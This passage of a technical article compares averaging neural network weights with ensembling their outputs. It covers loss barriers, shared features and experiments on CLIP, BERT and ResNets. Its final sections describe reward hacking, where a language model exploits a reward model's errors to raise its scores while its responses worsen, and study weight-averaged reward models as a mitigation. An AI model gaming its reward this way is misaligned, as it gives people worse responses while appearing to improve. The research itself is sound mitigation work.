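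*Pre-training under infinite compute* provides the clearest evidence that averaging needs more than good, diverse models. It compares weight averaging with output ensembles in two settings. In the first, the researchers pretrained 300-million-parameter language models from separate random weights on 200 million tokens, then tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks covering science and everyday physical reasoning, where guessing would score about 33%. In the second, they continued training copies of one pretrained model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, then tested them on three mathematics benchmarks.

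| Mean benchmark score | One model | Two members | Four members | Eight members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining, output ensemble | 58.47% | 60.43% | 62.45% | – |
| Separate pretraining, weight average | – | 35.37% | 34.71% | – |
| Continued pretraining, output ensemble | 35.82% | 38.79% | 40.35% | 40.58% |
| Continued pretraining, weight average | – | 38.91% | 40.98% | 41.34% |

The separately pretrained models were diverse enough for an ensemble of four to gain four points over one model, so a lack of diversity can't explain why their weight average did little better than guessing. In the second setting, the models shared a starting point, and averaging their weights worked as well as averaging their outputs.

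In the second setting, the gains also grew with the number of members roughly as the variance formula predicts. The factor 1 − 1/M implies that four members should gain 1.5 times as much as two, and eight members 1.75 times as much. The measured ratios were 1.53 and 1.60 for the ensembles, and 1.67 and 1.79 for the weight averages. Cancelling independent noise in a quadratic bowl gives the same factor, so these ratios don't favour the ensemble explanation over the noise one.

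The weight averages' small lead over the ensembles is less certain. With eight members, it was 0.76 points, and almost all of it came from GSM8K, where the averages scored 54.96% and the ensembles 52.99%. On the other two benchmarks, the averages led by about 0.2 and 0.1 points. But the lead may not be due to chance, because Ramé and colleagues found a similar one on OfficeHome.

### When fine-tuned models land in different basins

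Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are not always linearly connected. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied fine-tunings of BERT that differed only in random seed, which set the data order and the starting weights of the final layer. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Some models learn the shortcut of answering yes if the two sentences share the same words. This usually works on ordinary data but fails on a pair such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat".

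The researchers took the five models that did best on such trick pairs and the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected, but large barriers separated the two groups. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary validation data, which contained no trick pairs.

Juneja and colleagues then grouped the models using the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair. A model's group predicted its accuracy on the trick pairs much better than its sharpness did. One group relied on shared words regardless of their order, while the other was sensitive to sentence structure but tended to use a different shortcut based on that structure. The team also found separate groups on two other tasks, detecting paraphrases and judging grammar, although outliers on the grammar task were extremely rare.

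Neuron order probably does not explain these barriers, because the matching method from *Git Re-Basin* left the neurons in their original order when the researchers applied it within each attention head. Longer training did not generally remove the separation between groups either. On the paraphrase task, models near the boundary sometimes moved towards the better group, but models near the centre of a group moved closer to it.

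Models with different strategies should make the most usefully different errors, but the loss barrier between them makes them hard to average. Models with the same strategy are easy to average, but they share that strategy's errors. Averaging two models that relied on shared words lowered their loss on the trick pairs but did not consistently raise their accuracy. The average may just have been less confident in its wrong answers.

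### Connectivity and shared mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested the link between connectivity and strategy by planting a shortcut in CIFAR-10 images, a small box whose position depended on the correct class. They trained one ResNet-18 on these images and another on images without boxes. Moving the boxes to random positions greatly lowered the first network's accuracy but did not affect the second's.

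The researchers found curved paths of low loss between the two networks, but the straight line had a barrier, even after they reordered the neurons. They say that two models use similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave the loss of both unaffected. They conclude that two models that are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, use different mechanisms.

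The reverse does not follow, although Song and Zheng describe the result as showing that a low-loss line implies similar mechanisms. Models connected by such a line can behave quite differently. For example, fine-tuning made Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP model better on ImageNet and worse on the shifted test sets, yet the model halfway between the original and fine-tuned versions beat both. If one language model refuses harmful requests, a low barrier between it and another model would likewise be poor evidence that the other refuses them too, or that their average would.

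Connectivity can still be a sign that fine-tuning has changed less than it appears to. Lubana and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data can leave a model relying on a misleading clue, and such fine-tuning often leaves the model connected to the original. Their own fine-tuning method, which deliberately breaks this connection, reduced reliance on the clue more effectively than other recent methods did.

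*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that different optimisers can lead to solutions separated by a loss barrier, even on the same problem. In practice, fine-tuned language models have often stayed nearly connected. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured the barriers between pairs of models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that restricts how the weights can change. The barriers grew with training but stayed below 0.35.

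## How closely a merged model follows the output ensemble

A low loss barrier makes it possible to average two networks, but the averaged network may not give the same answers as their output ensemble. The two methods are identical in one simple case, and adding the complications of real networks to that case shows how far both methods improve performance in the same way.

### Where the explanations coincide

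Suppose a network's output is linear in its weights, so that f(x; θ) = φ(x) · θ. This is the case when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, and φ(x) is then the list of features that reaches that layer. It makes no difference whether we take the mean before or after multiplying by φ(x):

```
φ(x) · (mean of θ_m)    =  mean of (φ(x) · θ_m)
merged model's output   =  output ensemble's output
```

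This is true for any number of members and any loss, however far apart the weights are.

If the loss is half the squared error, the noise explanation describes the same gain. The Hessian H is then the mean of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the inputs. If Σ is the covariance of the weights across training runs, then:

```
trace(HΣ)  =  mean over inputs of φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)
           =  mean over inputs of the variance of f(x; θ)
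```

The last step is the usual formula for the variance of a weighted sum, and this variance is what an ensemble reduces.

The curvature of the loss between two members also measures how much they disagree. If their weights differ by d, the second derivative of the loss along the line is dᵀHd, which equals the mean of (f₁ − f₀)². A quadratic's value at the midpoint is lower than the mean of its values at the two ends by an eighth of this second derivative. For the earlier predictions of 8 and 13, the difference is 25/8 = 3.125. This is half of the 6.25 in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity because the loss here is half the squared error.

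In this case, cancelling errors, cancelling noise and having a convex loss between the members are equivalent explanations. Flatness makes no difference, because the curvature is the same everywhere. The explanations can differ only when the output is not linear in the weights.

### What multiplication and activation functions change

Merging and ensembling can give different outputs even in a network with only two weights. In the toy network f(x) = a·b·x, suppose one member has a = 1 and b = 2, and the other has a = 2 and b = 1. Both output 2x, so their ensemble outputs 2x. Averaging the weights gives a merged model with a = b = 1.5, which outputs 2.25x.

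The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so:

```
merged model's output = ensemble's output − (covariance of a and b) × x
```

Here a is high where b is low. The covariance is −0.25, and the merged model's output is larger by 0.25x.

These members agree on every input, so their ensemble performs exactly as each member does, but the merged model can do better or worse. Suppose x = 1. If the right answer is 2.5, the members and the ensemble have a squared error of 0.25, and the merged model has a squared error of 0.0625. If the right answer is 2, the members and the ensemble make no error, and the merged model again has a squared error of 0.0625. Averaging weights can therefore help or hurt even when the members' predictions are identical.

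*Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes averaging weights and averaging features as equivalent when a model has no nonlinear activation function. This is true for a single layer, but the two methods give different results in the toy network, which has two layers and no activation function.

Activation functions are a second reason a merged model can differ from the output ensemble. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 3 in one member and −1 in the other. Averaging these inputs gives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The two results differ only when the inputs have opposite signs.

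*M-Loss* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected gap at one such unit. The estimate assumes that the pretrained model's input to the unit is equally likely to be anywhere between −k and k, and that fine-tuning shifts it by a random amount of typical size σ, much smaller than k. The expected gap is then proportional to σ²/k, because the chance of opposite signs is proportional to σ/k and the gap when they occur is proportional to σ. Halving the shifts therefore cuts the expected gap to a quarter, as in the Taylor expansion.

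This helps explain why fine-tuned models that stay near a shared starting point average well. But the estimate covers only the activation functions, so it would give zero for the toy network.

The differences can also build up from layer to layer. *REPAIR* (2022) studies merged networks whose originals were trained separately and had their neurons reordered to match. It reports that the merged network's activations vary less than the originals' and that this gap grows with depth. If two members' activations at a unit have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their mean has 75% of that variance. An output ensemble avoids this loss because it runs each member intact. Correcting the loss of variance reduced the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from 76% to 20%, so it accounted for much of their barrier.

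### A formula for the difference in loss

For two members with smooth outputs, Wortsman and colleagues derive an exact expression for how far the merged model's logits are from the ensemble's. If the second member has a share of α in both:

```
ensemble logits − merged logits
    = α(1 − α)/2 × (weighted mean of the logits' second derivative along the line)
```

The weights in this mean are largest at the merged model and fall to zero at the two ends. In the toy network, the output at x = 1 is 2 + t − t² as t goes from 0 to 1 along the line, so its second derivative is −2 everywhere. With α = ½, the formula gives ⅛ × (−2) = −0.25, which matches the ensemble's output of 2 minus the merged model's output of 2.25.

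They then derive an approximation for the difference in cross-entropy loss:

```
merged loss − ensemble loss  ≈  α(1 − α)/2 × (−C + β²V)
```

C is the second derivative of the merged model's loss with respect to α. V is the variance, across the possible answers, of the difference between the two members' logits, weighted by the merged model's probabilities and averaged over the inputs. β is a constant that multiplies all the logits to correct overconfidence or underconfidence.

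The approximation comes from the chain rule, which splits C into a part due to the curvature of the logits and a part due to the curvature of cross-entropy. The cross-entropy part is about β²V when the logits are not too far from linear in the weights. Subtracting it from C leaves the logit part, which accounts for the difference between the merged model and the ensemble. If the logits are exactly linear, C equals β²V and the difference is zero.

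If the loss is convex between the members, C is positive, which favours the merged model. V cannot be negative, so the second term can only favour the ensemble. The merged model should therefore do better than the ensemble when the effect of the loss's upward curvature outweighs the effect of disagreement between the members' logits.

V is small if the members have similar logits or if the merged model is confident. Suppose there are two possible answers and the members' logits differ by +1 for one and −1 for the other. If the merged model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the variance is 1. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the variance is about 0.04. With α = ½ and β = 1, the ensemble's advantage from this term falls from 0.125 to 0.005.

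Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs of CLIP models. The models differed in learning rate, data augmentation or random seed, and some pairs consisted of a fine-tuned model and its starting point. They evaluated each pair at 11 values of α on ImageNet and the five shifted test sets.

When models trained at the highest learning rate, 0.0001, were excluded, the predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences in both loss and error, and usually had the same sign as the difference in loss. The team did not expect the approximation to be accurate for those models, because they are far from their starting point. Fixing β at 1, instead of choosing it to calibrate the merged model, made the predictions of error much worse.

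The formula is more useful for explaining differences than for predicting them, because computing C requires measuring the merged model's loss on labelled data at several points along the line. Anyone with those measurements could compare the merged model with the ensemble directly.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

The CLIP models from the main soup experiment show how much the choice between the methods depends on the test data:

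| | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight average of all 72 models | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Output ensemble of all 72 models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The ensembles did better on ImageNet, and the weight averages did better under distribution shift. The greedy soup and greedy ensemble may contain different models, so some of the difference between them could come from selection. A smaller experiment avoids this by combining the same three models in each way. The models differed in how strongly their training images had been altered, and the experiment used two learning rates:

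| | ImageNet, rate 0.00001 | Shifted sets, rate 0.00001 | ImageNet, rate 0.00003 | Shifted sets, rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three models | 78.68% | 47.11% | 78.11% | 43.50% |
| Output ensemble | 80.17% | 49.36% | 80.19% | 46.33% |
| Weight average | 80.08% | 49.75% | 80.24% | 47.97% |
| One model trained to copy the ensemble | 79.88% | 47.49% | 79.79% | 45.63% |

On ImageNet, the weight average and the ensemble were within 0.1 points of each other. On the shifted sets, the weight average led by 0.4 points at the lower learning rate and 1.6 points at the higher one. The ensemble's gain over the mean member on these sets was 85% as large as the weight average's at the lower rate and 63% at the higher rate.

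A higher learning rate usually moves the members further apart, which increases the second-order difference between the methods. The difference helped the weight average in this experiment, but it does not always do so. When Wortsman and colleagues compared random pairs from the 72 models, the two methods had similar accuracy at low learning rates, and the ensemble did better at high ones.

The last row of the table shows distillation, which trains a single new network to reproduce an ensemble's outputs. Under distribution shift, the distilled models were less accurate than the ensembles and the weight averages were more accurate, so a weight average is not simply a compressed ensemble. The comparison is imperfect because the distilled models learned from the ensemble's outputs on training images, which may not teach them how the ensemble responds to sketches or unusual photographs.

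The soup also led the ensemble under distribution shift with the much larger ViT-G model. The greedy soup and greedy ensemble scored almost the same on ImageNet (90.94% and 90.93%), but the soup did better on the shifted sets (85.02% against 84.33%). Ramé and colleagues found a similar lead on OfficeHome's artworks when they averaged the weights from 20 runs. This may be because averaging weights favours features that the models share.

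### When the two methods give very different results

Averaging weights and averaging outputs can also give almost the same result outside image classification. *Discovering Physical Directions in Weight Space* (2026) combined two networks that predict solutions to differential equations. Averaging their weights gave an overall error of 0.165, and averaging their outputs at every step gave 0.164.

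The accuracy gap between a merged model and the output ensemble is much larger when the members have learned different tasks. In the *M-Loss* experiments, Wang and colleagues combined eight CLIP models, each fine-tuned on a different image dataset. The plain weight average had a mean accuracy of 65.90% across the eight tasks, while the output ensemble reached 78.56%. With a larger CLIP model, the scores were 79.46% and 85.56%.

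The gap varied widely between tasks. For the smaller model, the ensemble was 1.4 points ahead at recognising scenes and 28 points ahead at recognising traffic signs.

A more selective merging method narrowed the gap. It discarded the smallest weight changes and resolved sign conflicts before averaging, using the estimated difference from the ensemble to decide how much to discard. This raised the smaller model's score to 73.23% and the larger one's to 85.28%, nearly level with the ensemble.

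But on five datasets outside the eight training tasks, this method scored 63.46% with the smaller model, while the ensemble scored 72.20%. Weight averages have beaten ensembles under distribution shift when all the members learned the same task, but that lead does not extend to all unfamiliar data.

Even members trained on the same task can give very different results. For *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging*, Wang and colleagues combined ten VGG-19 networks on each of several image datasets:

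| Accuracy | Mean of the ten networks | Weight average of all ten | Output ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.37% | 92.90% | 93.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.34% | 69.63% | 75.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 59.90% | 62.31% | 63.28% |
| PathMNIST (tissue images) | 90.04% | 32.42% | 92.95% |
| CelebA (faces) | 92.91% | 53.19% | 93.44% |

The ensembles scored well on the tissue and face images, so the members' predictions were still useful. Averaging the members' weights destroyed most of that performance. Greedy soups avoided the collapse by leaving out incompatible members, and scored 88.48% and 93.06% on these two datasets.

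The ensemble's lead generally grew as the researchers combined more networks, and it was larger for vision transformers than for convolutional networks like VGG-19. The researchers suggest that transformers' internal features may be more sensitive to changes in the weights.

### Confidence

Two models with similar accuracy can produce different outputs. If each is 80% accurate, they could disagree on as many as 40% of the inputs. They could also choose the same answers with different confidence.

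A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right. Wortsman and colleagues compared the weight average and the ensemble of 20 models that differed only in random seed. The ensemble improved calibration, but the weight average had no comparable effect.

An ensemble becomes less confident on inputs where models from different training runs disagree. Suppose one model's logit for A exceeds its logit for B by 4, which gives A a probability of 98%. Another model's logit for B exceeds its logit for A by 2, which gives B a probability of 88%. When the logits are averaged, A leads by 1, and its probability is only 73%.

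If the merged model's logits matched the ensemble's, its calibration would match too. Their calibration differs, so their logits must differ as well, even when averaging the weights works well for accuracy. Multiplying all the logits by a constant can correct general overconfidence, but it cannot recover which inputs the members disagreed on.

### Small gains near the ends of the line

In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) looked for gains from merging networks that started from separate random weights, where the Taylor expansion gives no reason to expect the merged model to match the ensemble. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths and formed 50 pairs at each width. In each pair, they reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, then measured accuracy along the line between the two sets of weights.

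Accuracy rose slightly near each end, then fell towards the midpoint. For networks 16 times the usual width, the team used the training data to choose a mixture of 90% of one network's weights and 10% of its partner's. On the test set, this mixture was on average 0.18 points more accurate than the network that supplied the 90%. The gain fell to 0.12 points for networks 8 times the usual width and 0.05 points for those 4 times the usual width.

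To find out whether any small change to the weights would have helped, the researchers moved the same networks in other directions:

| Direction of the 10% move | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Towards the partner, with neurons matched | +0.181 points |
| Towards the partner, without matching | −0.073 points |
| Random direction, over the same distance | −0.002 points |
| Matched partner, with about half the weight differences reversed at random | −0.077 points |

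Only moving the weights towards the matched partner helped, so disturbing the weights does not by itself explain the gain. Adding random noise to the logits did not reproduce the gain either.

The gain was larger on CIFAR-100 (0.32 points) and in partly trained networks (0.73 points after 60 of the 250 training epochs). The need for matching is less clear in a simpler convolutional network, where matched pairs gained 0.054 points and unmatched pairs gained 0.050 at 16 times the usual width.

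Near the ends of the line, mixing two networks' outputs and mixing their weights gave similar accuracy. But the team found that the two methods changed the logits in quite different directions. If the logits had been linear in the weights, the directions would have been identical. Mixing weights also moved the probabilities only modestly toward those of an equal ensemble, much less than mixing outputs did.

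The individual predictions support the same conclusion. On average, the wide mixtures corrected about 60 of the original network's errors on the 10,000 test images. The partner network's first choice was correct on 40.7 of these images, and an unrelated third network's first choice was correct on 39.3. If the mixture had improved by adopting the partner's answers, we would expect the partner to be correct on clearly more of these images than the third network. Kiss and colleagues suggest that moving towards the partner instead sharpens the original network's own decisions, but they leave the explanation to future work.

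### Combining weight averaging with output averaging

If mixing weights does something that mixing outputs does not, using both might work better than either alone. Kiss and colleagues tested this by mixing the weights of networks A and B, then averaging the outputs of that mixture with those of B. They chose the mixing proportions on one part of the test data and measured the results on the rest. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

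| Fully trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.96% | 3.31% |
| Mixed weights | 95.16% | 3.14% |
| Ensemble, averaging logits | 95.79% | 2.60% |
| Mixed weights plus B, averaging logits | 95.85% | 2.56% |
| Ensemble, averaging probabilities | 95.74% | 1.50% |
| Mixed weights plus B, averaging probabilities | 95.82% | 1.50% |

If the logits were linear in the weights, the mixed ensemble would have no advantage over a tuned ordinary ensemble. Averaging the mixture's logits with B's would then give an ordinary logit ensemble of A and B with different shares. Any real advantage must therefore come from the logits' nonlinear dependence on the weights.

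The mixed ensemble led by only 0.06 points with averaged logits and 0.07 with averaged probabilities, and it had an extra setting to tune. But it also led after 60 epochs, by 0.24 and 0.26 points respectively. It still needs two forward passes, so it lacks the main practical advantage of weight averaging.

For these separately trained networks, mixing weights achieved only about a quarter of the ensemble's gain, and apparently in a different way. The claim that both methods gain in the same way is more accurate for models fine-tuned from a shared start on the same task, where most of the improvement in accuracy appears with both methods. Even for those models, an ensemble's results don't reliably predict the merged model's confidence or its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

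## Features that members share and features that they do not

Averaging the weights of several models that have learned the same task has often worked better on unfamiliar images than averaging their outputs. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on which features the models share. A feature is anything in the input that helps determine a network's answer, such as the shape of an animal or the background behind it.

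### Two wrong answers that average to a right one

Suppose a training set shows black dogs on floors, cows with spotted fur on grass, and brown camels on sand. One network learns to use shape and background, and another learns to use shape and fur. Both classify the training images correctly. Given a picture of a brown dog on grass, they produce these logits:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
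| Network using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

One network misclassifies the dog because of the grass and the other because of the brown fur, but their average classifies it correctly. Both networks use the dog's shape, so averaging leaves that evidence at full strength. Each misleading clue affects only one network, so averaging halves its effect.

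WiSE-FT, introduced by Wortsman and colleagues, interpolates between CLIP's weights before and after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found many test images that the original and fine-tuned models both got wrong but the weight-averaged model got right. These corrections were much more common than cases where both models were right and the average was wrong, which made up about 0.5% of the images in each dataset. The corrections were especially common on the five shifted test sets.

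Some of these corrections could be accidents, since a nonlinear network's answers can change unpredictably when its weights change. The researchers subtract the 0.5% as an estimate of how often that happens, and a substantial number of corrections remain. Maps of the image regions that each model relied on also showed that the averaged model used a wider range of features than either original. But an output ensemble can correct shared mistakes in the same way, so these findings don't yet explain why averaging the weights works better.

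### Counting reliable features and unreliable clues

Lin and colleagues analyse a simplified network with two layers. The first, a selector, is a list of zeros and ones that picks out some of the input's features and adds them together. The second, a classifier, turns the sum into a score for each of three classes. After training on unlimited data, the classifier adds one to a class's score for every selected feature that indicates that class.

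Reliable features always point to the right class. Unreliable features always did in training but may not in testing. Suppose that in testing each unreliable feature behaves as it did in training with probability 0.1, and otherwise points to one of the three classes at random. It then points to the right class with probability 0.4 and to each wrong class with probability 0.3.

A member that uses two reliable features and three clues always gives the right class at least two points. It can go wrong in two ways:

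- All three clues point to the same wrong class, which wins by three points to two. The probability is 2 × 0.3³ = 5.4%.
- Two clues point to one wrong class and the remaining clue points to the other, so there is a tie at two points. The probability is 6 × 0.3³ = 16.2%, and the member guesses wrong in half of these cases.

The error rate is 5.4% + 8.1% = 13.5%, so the member is 86.5% accurate. (The paper's statement of this result implies 91.9%, which counts the ties but leaves out the outright losses. Its proof and simulations agree with 86.5%.)

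In an output ensemble of two such members with no features in common, the right class has at least four points, and a wrong class needs at least five of the six clues to win outright. Counting wins and ties in the same way gives an accuracy of 97.3%. The ensemble does better than its members because it uses more clues, which are less likely to favour the same wrong class. The members had unlimited data, so the improvement does not come from smoothing out noise in the training data.

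The members need different clues for this to work. The researchers tested this with pictures of digits that included 32 coloured patches. In one version each patch was a separate clue to the digit, and in the other all 32 patches had the same colour and so formed a single clue. On test images, each clue lost its training meaning with probability 0.8:

| Accuracy of the output ensemble | One network | Two networks | Sixteen networks |
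|---|---|---|---|
| 32 separate clues | 49.3% | 56.0% | 64.9% |
| One clue repeated 32 times | 27.9% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

The failure with a single clue matches the failure on ColoredMNIST, where every run learned to rely on the same colour. The team did not test weight averaging here because they had no suitable pretrained model to fine-tune the members from.

### Why averaging weights favours shared features

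Let w₁ and w₂ be the members' classifiers, and let s₁(x) and s₂(x) be the sums of the features that their selectors pick out of an input x. Then:

```
output ensemble  =  ½ [ w₁ · s₁(x) + w₂ · s₂(x) ]
weight average   =  ½ (w₁ + w₂) · ½ [ s₁(x) + s₂(x) ]
```

A feature that only one member uses counts ½ in the output ensemble, because only one of the two outputs includes it. In the weight average it counts ½ × ½ = ¼, because the merged selector passes it on at half strength and the merged classifier gives it half the usual weight. A feature that both members use counts 1 with either method, so shared features count twice as much as unshared ones in the ensemble and four times as much in the weight average.

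*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) extends this to many members. If a share p of the members has learned a feature, its contribution is scaled by p in the output ensemble and by p² in the weight average. In the ensemble, a feature learned by nine members in ten is scaled by 0.9 and one learned by one in ten is scaled by 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. In the weight average, the factors are 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 to 1.

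Whether this helps depends on which features the members share. The next table uses two members that each have two reliable features and three clues, as before, and are each 86.5% accurate:

| What the members have in common | Output ensemble | Weight average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| One reliable feature | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| One reliable feature and one clue | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| One clue | 94.6% | 75.5% |

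Lin and colleagues work out the cases with nothing in common and with one feature of each kind, and the same counting gives the other two. (Their formulas for the mixed case have the two methods the wrong way round, but their simulations put the weight average slightly ahead.)

If the members share no features, averaging their weights halves every score compared with the ensemble, so both methods predict the same class. If they share a reliable feature, the weight average is almost always right. If they share only a misleading clue, the weight average does worse than either member, because that clue counts as much as all four reliable features together.

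The weight average can gain more in larger examples. The team simulated members with five reliable features and 20 clues each. The members had four of the reliable features and one clue in common. They were about 94% accurate, while the output ensemble was 98.9% accurate and the weight average 99.9%.

### Do real models share the reliable features?

Weight averaging performs better only if the members share enough of their reliable features and not too many of their unreliable ones. Lin and colleagues suspect that this is common, because a task may have only a few reliable features, which most training runs learn, and many unreliable ones, with each run learning a different selection. They call this a conjecture that needs more research.

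They tested this indirectly. The original CLIP and the version fine-tuned on ImageNet should both use reliable features for recognising ImageNet's classes, and averaging their weights worked better than ensembling their outputs on the shifted ImageNet test sets. Fine-tuning on ImageNet should add few reliable features for telling apart scenes, car models, textures or foods, and on datasets of those, averaging the weights worked no better than ensembling the outputs.

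The *M-Loss* experiments point the same way, since an ensemble of models fine-tuned for eight different tasks did better than their merged model on five further datasets. But these comparisons rely on guesses about which features the models share, because nobody measured those features directly. The datasets also differ in other ways.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extends the shared-feature model to members trained on different tasks and uses it to study averages of a language model's weights from before and after preference training.

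### How much of a real network follows the p² rule

The derivation assumes that the features are orthogonal, so one member's classifier does not respond to a feature that only the other member selects. It also assumes that a member either uses a feature fully or ignores it. Real features can overlap, and a network can use them to different degrees.

Fine-tuned models also start from the same weights, which limits how much of their output can follow the rule. Lin and colleagues expand the output of a two-layer ReLU network around its pretrained weights and get three kinds of term:

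- The output of the pretrained network, which is the same for every member.
- The effect of changing one layer while the other keeps its pretrained weights. This is linear in the changes, so averaging weights and averaging outputs give the same result.
- The effect of the changes in both layers multiplied together.

The effect is scaled by p² instead of p only when it depends on the product of two weight changes. If the pretrained network already computes a feature, and a share p of the members learns to give it more influence in the final layer, averaging the weights scales the effect of that change by about p, as averaging the outputs does.

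Ramé and colleagues say that with L layers the rule would become pᴸ. This agrees with Ito and colleagues' rule for two very wide networks trained separately, in which p is ½. But pᴸ cannot describe the whole output of a fine-tuned model. In a model with 24 layers, a feature that 90% of the members had learned would count for only 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, and averages of fine-tuned models generally keep much more of what their members learned.

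### When one member is overconfident

A member with larger logits has more influence on the average. If a model's logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 1, the leading class has a probability of about 58%. Multiplying the logits by five raises that probability to 99% without changing the model's answer.

If the logits of one of the two members that have no features in common become more than five times as large, that member alone determines the average's answer, except where its own scores are tied. The accuracy of the weight average then falls from 97.3% to 93.5%, although neither member has become less accurate.

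Lin and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in WiSE-FT. On the photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them, the fine-tuned CLIP model was right only 37% of the time but had an average confidence above 70%. The original CLIP was much better calibrated. This helps explain why, on some shifted test sets, the average did worse than the more successful model when only one model was right, even though it corrected many mistakes that both made.

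The researchers tried to prevent the overconfidence during fine-tuning. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1, and Mixup blends the labels of training images along with the images themselves. They then averaged each fine-tuned model with the original CLIP, which scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 58.1% on the shifted sets:

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet, fine-tuned model | ImageNet, average with original | Shifted sets, fine-tuned model | Shifted sets, average with original |
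|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 81.7% | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Label smoothing | 82.0% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 83.0% | 81.5% | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Both | 82.9% | 81.6% | 56.6% | 64.9% |

Using both methods raised accuracy under distribution shift by 1.9 points for the average and 2.8 points for the fine-tuned model, so some of the average's gain could have come from a better member instead of a better balance between the members. Label smoothing alone is more informative, because it improved the fine-tuned model by only half a point and the average by 0.9 points. Flipping, rotating or recolouring the training images did not reduce the overconfidence, and the averages then scored only 63.1% to 63.4%.

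As a further check, the team gave the ordinary fine-tuned model a smaller share of the average. Changing its share of the final layer alone made no difference, while changing its share of the whole network raised the score to 64.1%. But they chose the best of four shares separately for each shifted test set, which would favour this method even if confidence had nothing to do with it. A smaller share also weakens everything else that fine-tuning changed.

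The most direct evidence comes from images that the original CLIP classified correctly and the fine-tuned model did not. Those that the ordinary average also classified correctly made up 10.6% of all the shifted test images, and this share rose to 13.4% for the average made with both methods. We would expect this increase if the fine-tuned model's wrong answers had been outweighing the original's correct ones in the ordinary average.

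### Averaging reward models

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a network that rates responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Reward hacking occurs when the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so its scores rise while its responses get worse.

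For WARM (weight averaged reward models), Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate and other settings, and then averaged their weights. Some members also started from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning run, which made them more diverse while keeping them linearly connected. The reward models were trained to pick the better of two summaries, using labels from PaLM-L, a much larger language model.

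Averaging two reward models' weights gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their outputs on 92,000 pairs of summaries from unfamiliar sources. The team then swapped 25% of the training labels at random to see where the methods differ. A network can reproduce a wrong label only by memorising details of that example, and separate runs tend to memorise different details. By the p² rule, averaging weights should suppress these details more than averaging outputs does.

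The results on the different groups of examples agreed with this:

| Examples | Weight average compared with output ensemble |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | Reproduced far fewer of the wrong labels |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
| New pairs from the same sources | As accurate or slightly more |
| Pairs from unfamiliar sources | More accurate |

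This pattern would not appear if an output ensemble were interchangeable with the weight average, so the test supports the view that averaging weights favours what the runs have in common. However, the advantage on unfamiliar summaries was small, at less than one percentage point in the pair of reward models that the team plotted. The test also used random mistakes, which are the easiest kind to cancel. If labellers consistently preferred longer summaries, every run could learn that preference.

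The team next used the reward models to choose the best of up to 1,000 candidate summaries. Summaries chosen by an average of six reward models beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons. They also won more than half of their comparisons against summaries chosen by a single reward model, an average of two, or an output ensemble of two.

During reinforcement learning, the team tracked reward hacking with a larger reward model that was not used in training. Its scores rose, then collapsed as the language model exploited the reward it was training on. Averaging more reward models, up to six, delayed the collapse and raised the peak. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak any higher, perhaps because the four additional models were less accurate.

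The language model trained with a weight average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. PaLM-L judged these comparisons and had also labelled the training data, so the figure measures agreement with the source of the labels, not with people. The comparisons also did not include output ensembles. To limit computation, the team ran an output ensemble of only two reward models. It did worse than a weight average of two, but the team did not compare the methods with six members each.

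### Errors that every reward model makes

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model mainly rewards length, their average will probably do the same. A feature that every member uses has p = 1, so it counts in full whether we average outputs or weights.

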